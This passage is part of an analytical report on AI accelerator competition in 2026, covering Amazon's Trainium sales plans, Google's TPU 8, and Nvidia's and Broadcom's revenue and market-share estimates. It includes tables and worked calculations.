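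Amazon also expects Trainium to eventually save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending, according to the April letter. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon's own chips give AWS "structural cost advantages". Inference provides well over half of AWS's AI revenue, so those savings recur as long as customers keep using the models.

Google is more than a year ahead in supplying chips to other companies' data centers. It recorded revenue from such sales in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Amazon has so far offered Trainium only through AWS. Jassy said in October that customers wanted Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it there "late in 2027", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Amazon named no price or customers. Jassy described the plan as a multibillion-dollar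 business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

Amazon has begun to prepare for these sales. *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Amazon is testing Trainium in data centers it didn't build and with other makers' network equipment. It plans to sell complete systems first. In December 2025, Amazon also moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. A chip business inside AWS would have had less reason to supply AWS's competitors.

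Xie and colleagues say that the first chip on sale will be Trainium3, which will be almost two years old by late 2027. Amazon could then keep the scarcer Trainium4 for its own cloud. It also has a financial reason to sell systems outright, because doing so would shift part of its AI spending to buyers. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, mostly because of that spending.

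Google and Amazon both depend heavily on Anthropic, and both own shares in it. Google has more at stake, since Anthropic owes it at least $121.3 billion and has also leased equipment, very probably TPUs, for another $125 billion or more. Amazon has a smaller contract with Anthropic and has also signed one with OpenAI. If Anthropic stops using some of its TPUs, Google can run its own Gemini models on them. Amazon's models have far fewer users, so it would need other customers for idle Trainium chips, most likely through Bedrock.

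Neither company is close to giving up Nvidia's GPUs. Garman says AWS has the world's largest fleet of them, and it will add two million over the next two years. Nvidia's estimate for OpenAI implies $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. At that rate, the two million GPUs would cost Amazon $200 billion to $267 billion, many times the yearly revenue of its own chip business.

Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year. If about a million of those are Nvidia GPUs, more than half are probably Amazon's own chips, although Nvidia would still receive most of the money.

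Nvidia may also earn money from Trainium4. Amazon is designing the chip to support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's links, and Nvidia says this will help Amazon deploy Trainium4 faster. But the latest specifications list the speed of Amazon's own NeuronLink, so NVLink may be only an option. Google connects its TPUs with its own links and has no comparable arrangement.

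### Whether Trainium competes with TPUs

For now, Amazon and Google compete more for parts than for customers. Trainium3 and, very probably, TPU 8 are made on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, and both use HBM3e, so a larger order from one company can leave less for the other. The biggest buyers want as many chips as they can get. Anthropic signed large agreements with both companies within weeks of each other, and OpenAI reportedly planned to buy TPUs after it had committed to Trainium. Amazon's growth therefore mostly adds to the pressure on Nvidia, because a developer's threat to leave Nvidia is more believable if it has two other suppliers, particularly when either may run out.

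That will change when supply catches up with demand. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium systems late in 2027, and forecasters expect Google to sell $108 billion to $138 billion of TPU systems in 2028. Both would offer cheaper inference to the same small group of companies that can adapt their software. Amazon could take orders that forecasters expect Google to win, and the two could force each other's prices down.

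Software is making it easier to move between Google's and Amazon's chips. Trainium now runs PyTorch in eager mode, as TPUs do with TorchTPU. Chen and Patel tried it for a couple of weeks and liked it, though they ran into bugs and found it nowhere near as mature as CUDA. Developers who keep a model in standard PyTorch can test it on both chips without rewriting it from scratch, though they will still need to tune it for each. Google and Amazon both need this portability to win customers from Nvidia, but it also makes it easier for those customers to switch between the two.

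## Whether Nvidia's market share has moved since the launch

Nvidia's AI sales doubled in the year to October 2026, but Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, increased its AI sales faster. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined AI revenue fell from about 89% to 83%. Its share of the world's AI computing capacity was still about 60% in November. TPU 8 cannot have affected either figure much, because it was apparently still not on general sale in early December.

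### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia has reported three quarters since Google announced TPU 8 on 22 April. The first ended four days after the launch, so it is a good baseline. The October split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and the April split is calculated from growth rates that Colette Kress gave in August.

| Quarter ended | Data center revenue | Change from previous quarter | From hyperscalers | From other customers |
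|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $75 billion | | About $43 billion | About $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $89 billion | 19% | $49 billion | $40 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 21% | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion |

Nvidia's data center revenue grew 43% in two quarters. Hyperscalers, several of which design their own chips, bought 40% more from Nvidia, and other customers bought 48% more.

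The gap between the two groups is much wider over a full year. In the October quarter, total data center revenue was up 110% from a year earlier, and revenue from customers other than hyperscalers was up 195%. The hyperscalers' growth follows from those two figures:

All customers, October 2025: $107.6 billion ÷ 2.10 = $51.2 billion

Other customers, October 2025: $47.5 billion ÷ 2.95 = $16.1 billion

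Hyperscalers, October 2025: $51.2 billion − $16.1 billion = $35.1 billion

Hyperscalers' growth: $60.1 billion ÷ $35.1 billion = 1.71, or 71%

Slower growth could mean that Google and Amazon are meeting more of their needs with TPUs and Trainium. But hyperscalers also rent Nvidia systems from neoclouds, so the gap is only weak evidence that they are turning to their own chips.

Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the January quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter. The January quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Supply is probably limiting growth more than demand is, since Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. The company also forecast that its gross margin would fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, which could equally reflect more expensive parts or lower prices.

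### Google's and Broadcom's sales

Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Thomas Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, as Haranas reports, but Alphabet didn't publish the amount. Google Cloud's revenue also includes TPU rentals, which Alphabet doesn't report separately either.

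Google Cloud's second-quarter revenue was $24.8 billion, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). That was $5.9 billion more than in the previous quarter. If TPU systems had brought in that entire increase, their sales would have equaled 5.5% of Nvidia's data center revenue. The true figure is probably much lower, because Kurian said Google's ordinary cloud platform contributed most to the growth.

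In September, Kurian said Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler competitor's. He was comparing Google with companies such as Amazon, not Nvidia.

Broadcom's results are more useful because they include TPUs that Google keeps and many that go to other companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion for the quarter ended 2 August, up 221% from a year earlier. Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the following quarter, up 236%.

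| | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data center revenue | $51.2 billion | $89 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $6.5 billion | $16.7 billion | $21.7 billion (forecast) |
| Nvidia's share of the two | 89% | 84% | 83% |

Nvidia's share fell by about six percentage points in a year, but only one of those points came after the summer. The comparison is rough because Broadcom's figure includes networking chips and accelerators for other customers, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño. The comparison also leaves out AMD, Amazon and any TPUs that Google gets through MediaTek.

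Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company could ship "significantly more" than its outlook, but he wasn't sure that customers could install the extra chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

### Why estimates of market share disagree

Suppose two companies each make a chip for $10,000, and the chips do equal amounts of work. The first company sells its chip for $40,000. The second uses its own chip, which an analyst counts at its $10,000 cost. The first company then supplies half of the computing but accounts for 80% of the spending ($40,000 ÷ $50,000).

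If the second company starts selling its chip for $30,000, the first company's share of spending drops to 57% ($40,000 ÷ $70,000), although neither company has made more chips or done more work. Google has begun selling TPUs to outsiders, and as it sells more, Nvidia's share of revenue will fall even if its share of computing stays the same.

Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, has the same problem. It values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, but TPUs at the price Google pays its suppliers. Epoch AI plans to adjust the TPU prices to reflect what outside customers pay.

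The table shows how much each designer's share of the chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 depends on the measure used. The shares are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Designer | Share of chips | Share of computing capacity | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 61% | 80% |
| Google | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 17% | 10% | 2% |
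| AMD | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 6% |

In the same three months, Nvidia had less than half of the chips, three-fifths of the computing capacity and four-fifths of the spending. Amazon's share of spending is too low because the data include no price for its older chips, but correcting that wouldn't change the pattern.

Counting chips gives too much weight to small ones. Google's most common TPU that quarter, the v5e, had a fifth of the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 and cost about a ninth as much. But about a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold were H20s, which it made for China to comply with US export rules and which had 15% of the H100's speed.

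Export controls on China also make it harder to judge how TPUs have affected Nvidia's worldwide share, because they would have reduced that share even if Google had never sold a TPU. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's chips for China made up around 15% of its sales while it could legally export them, most recently until April 2025. Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter includes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers.

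### The newest estimates

| Measure | Source | Date | Nvidia's share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | GO Markets, crediting IDC | Around April 2026 | 81% | Much of the value of chips that companies make for themselves |
| Chips sold | Calculated from Epoch AI | Third quarter of 2024 | 47% | Differences in speed and price |
| Computing capacity | Epoch AI | January 2026 | Over 60% | Smaller designers, such as Microsoft and Meta |
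| Computing capacity | Hindustan Times | November 2026 | About three-fifths | Differences in price |

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by that of an H100, so one Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure doesn't account for how much of its peak speed a chip reaches in use. Epoch AI's totals also include chips waiting to be installed and chips that owners have retired.

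The drop from "over 60%" to "about three-fifths" is too small to count as a change. Epoch AI says most of its ranges for chip sales span roughly a factor of two, and its estimates can shift a lot with new information. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPU generations Google had been buying, which raised its estimate of TPU computing capacity by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. In March, it used figures from Amazon to cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

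Researchers' choice of chips hasn't changed either. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the accelerators named in AI papers and projects that Nvidia will have about 91% of mentions in 2026. Nvidia's mentions are growing by 10.9%, almost exactly as fast as the total. The count leaves out work by developers who don't disclose their chips, which includes much of the largest-scale training. The count is better evidence of how many researchers still use Nvidia's software than of who is buying the most chips.

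### Google's share of new chips

Nvidia's share of the world's total computing capacity changes slowly because that total includes several years of purchases, so a change should appear sooner in the newest deliveries. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

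To find Google's share, one also needs a total for all designers. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's data give totals of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for the second quarter of 2024 and 1.36 million for the third. Two years of growth would multiply each by 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25:

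| | All designers | Broadcom's TPUs | TPU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 7.0 million | 1.0 million | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 8.5 million | 2.0 million | 24% |

Google's share of new computing capacity was 13% in the third quarter of 2024. On these figures, it hardly changed for almost two years and then rose by about ten percentage points in three months. If every other designer lost the same proportion of its share, Nvidia's would have dropped from about 60% to 53–54%.

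This is the best sign that TPUs have begun to take share from Nvidia, but it is rough. The totals are accurate only if sales followed the trend exactly, and a few large deliveries could have made one quarter look unusually good for Google.

Such a drop would barely change Nvidia's share of all chips in use. Total capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year, so each quarter's new chips make up about 25% of the total. If Nvidia's share of those new chips fell by seven points, its share of the total would fall by less than two points, to about 60%.

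Nvidia may already have regained some of its lost share. Its $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the October quarter amount to 150,000 to 200,000 GPUs at $100,000 to $133,000 each. A Rubin GPU is nearly nine times as fast as an H100 on eight-bit numbers, assuming it runs them at half its four-bit training speed. The new GPUs would have added 1.3 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as Broadcom's TPUs add in a quarter. Nvidia was also still selling many Blackwell GPUs. Shares of new capacity may keep swinging as each company releases a faster chip.

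### How the stock market reacted

On October 27, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle announced that it would rent them out. Google Cloud reported record growth the next day. Despite this good news, Alphabet's shares fell nearly 12% on October 29.

The fall had other causes. 东方财富网's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, says Alphabet's revenue, adjusted earnings and free cash flow all missed forecasts. Alphabet also planned to raise its capital spending further. Investors could have sold the shares for these reasons even if they welcomed the TPU news.

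Nvidia's share price fell too, by about 13% after it announced record results on 17 November, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). The US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounting, and Jensen Huang had resigned five days before the results, so the fall is not reliable evidence of competition from TPUs.

Share prices respond only to what investors didn't already expect. When Google announced TPU 8 on 22 April, investors had known for months about Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs, and for sixteen days about its later, larger order. Google's and Nvidia's share prices would already have reflected much of the expected competition, so the reaction that day can't measure how much TPUs matter to Nvidia.

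A fall in Nvidia's share price that clearly followed TPU news could mean that investors expected it to sell fewer chips, or to sell just as many at lower prices. Oracle's shares rose 5% on the day of its TPU announcement, but it also expanded its agreement with Nvidia that day. Share price moves after several announcements, each compared with how other technology shares moved at the time, would be better evidence than the move on any single day.

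### Whether TPU 8 can have caused the change

Most of Nvidia's decline against Broadcom, from 89% to 84%, had happened by the end of July, about three months after Google announced TPU 8. Chips take months to make and package, so buyers must have ordered most of that quarter's deliveries before the launch. Anthropic's October 2025 order, which was for Ironwood, is the most likely cause of the rise in Broadcom's sales.

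Google had a large stock of TPUs before it launched TPU 8. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google already had more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of its own chips.

The summer's deliveries may have included some TPU 8t chips. Josh You's figures imply an average of 2.5 H100-equivalents per TPU (2 million ÷ 800,000). An Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 and a TPU 8t would count as about 3.15, so the average would be 2.5 if roughly a quarter of the chips were 8t. But both of his figures are rounded. If Broadcom shipped 870,000 chips, the average would be about 2.3, which Ironwood alone would explain.

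TPU 8 could already have influenced orders for future delivery. Most of the revenue from Google's agreements to sell TPU systems should arrive in 2027, when Oracle also plans to start renting out TPU 8t and 8i. TPU 8 could noticeably affect Nvidia's share in results for the first half of that year at the earliest.
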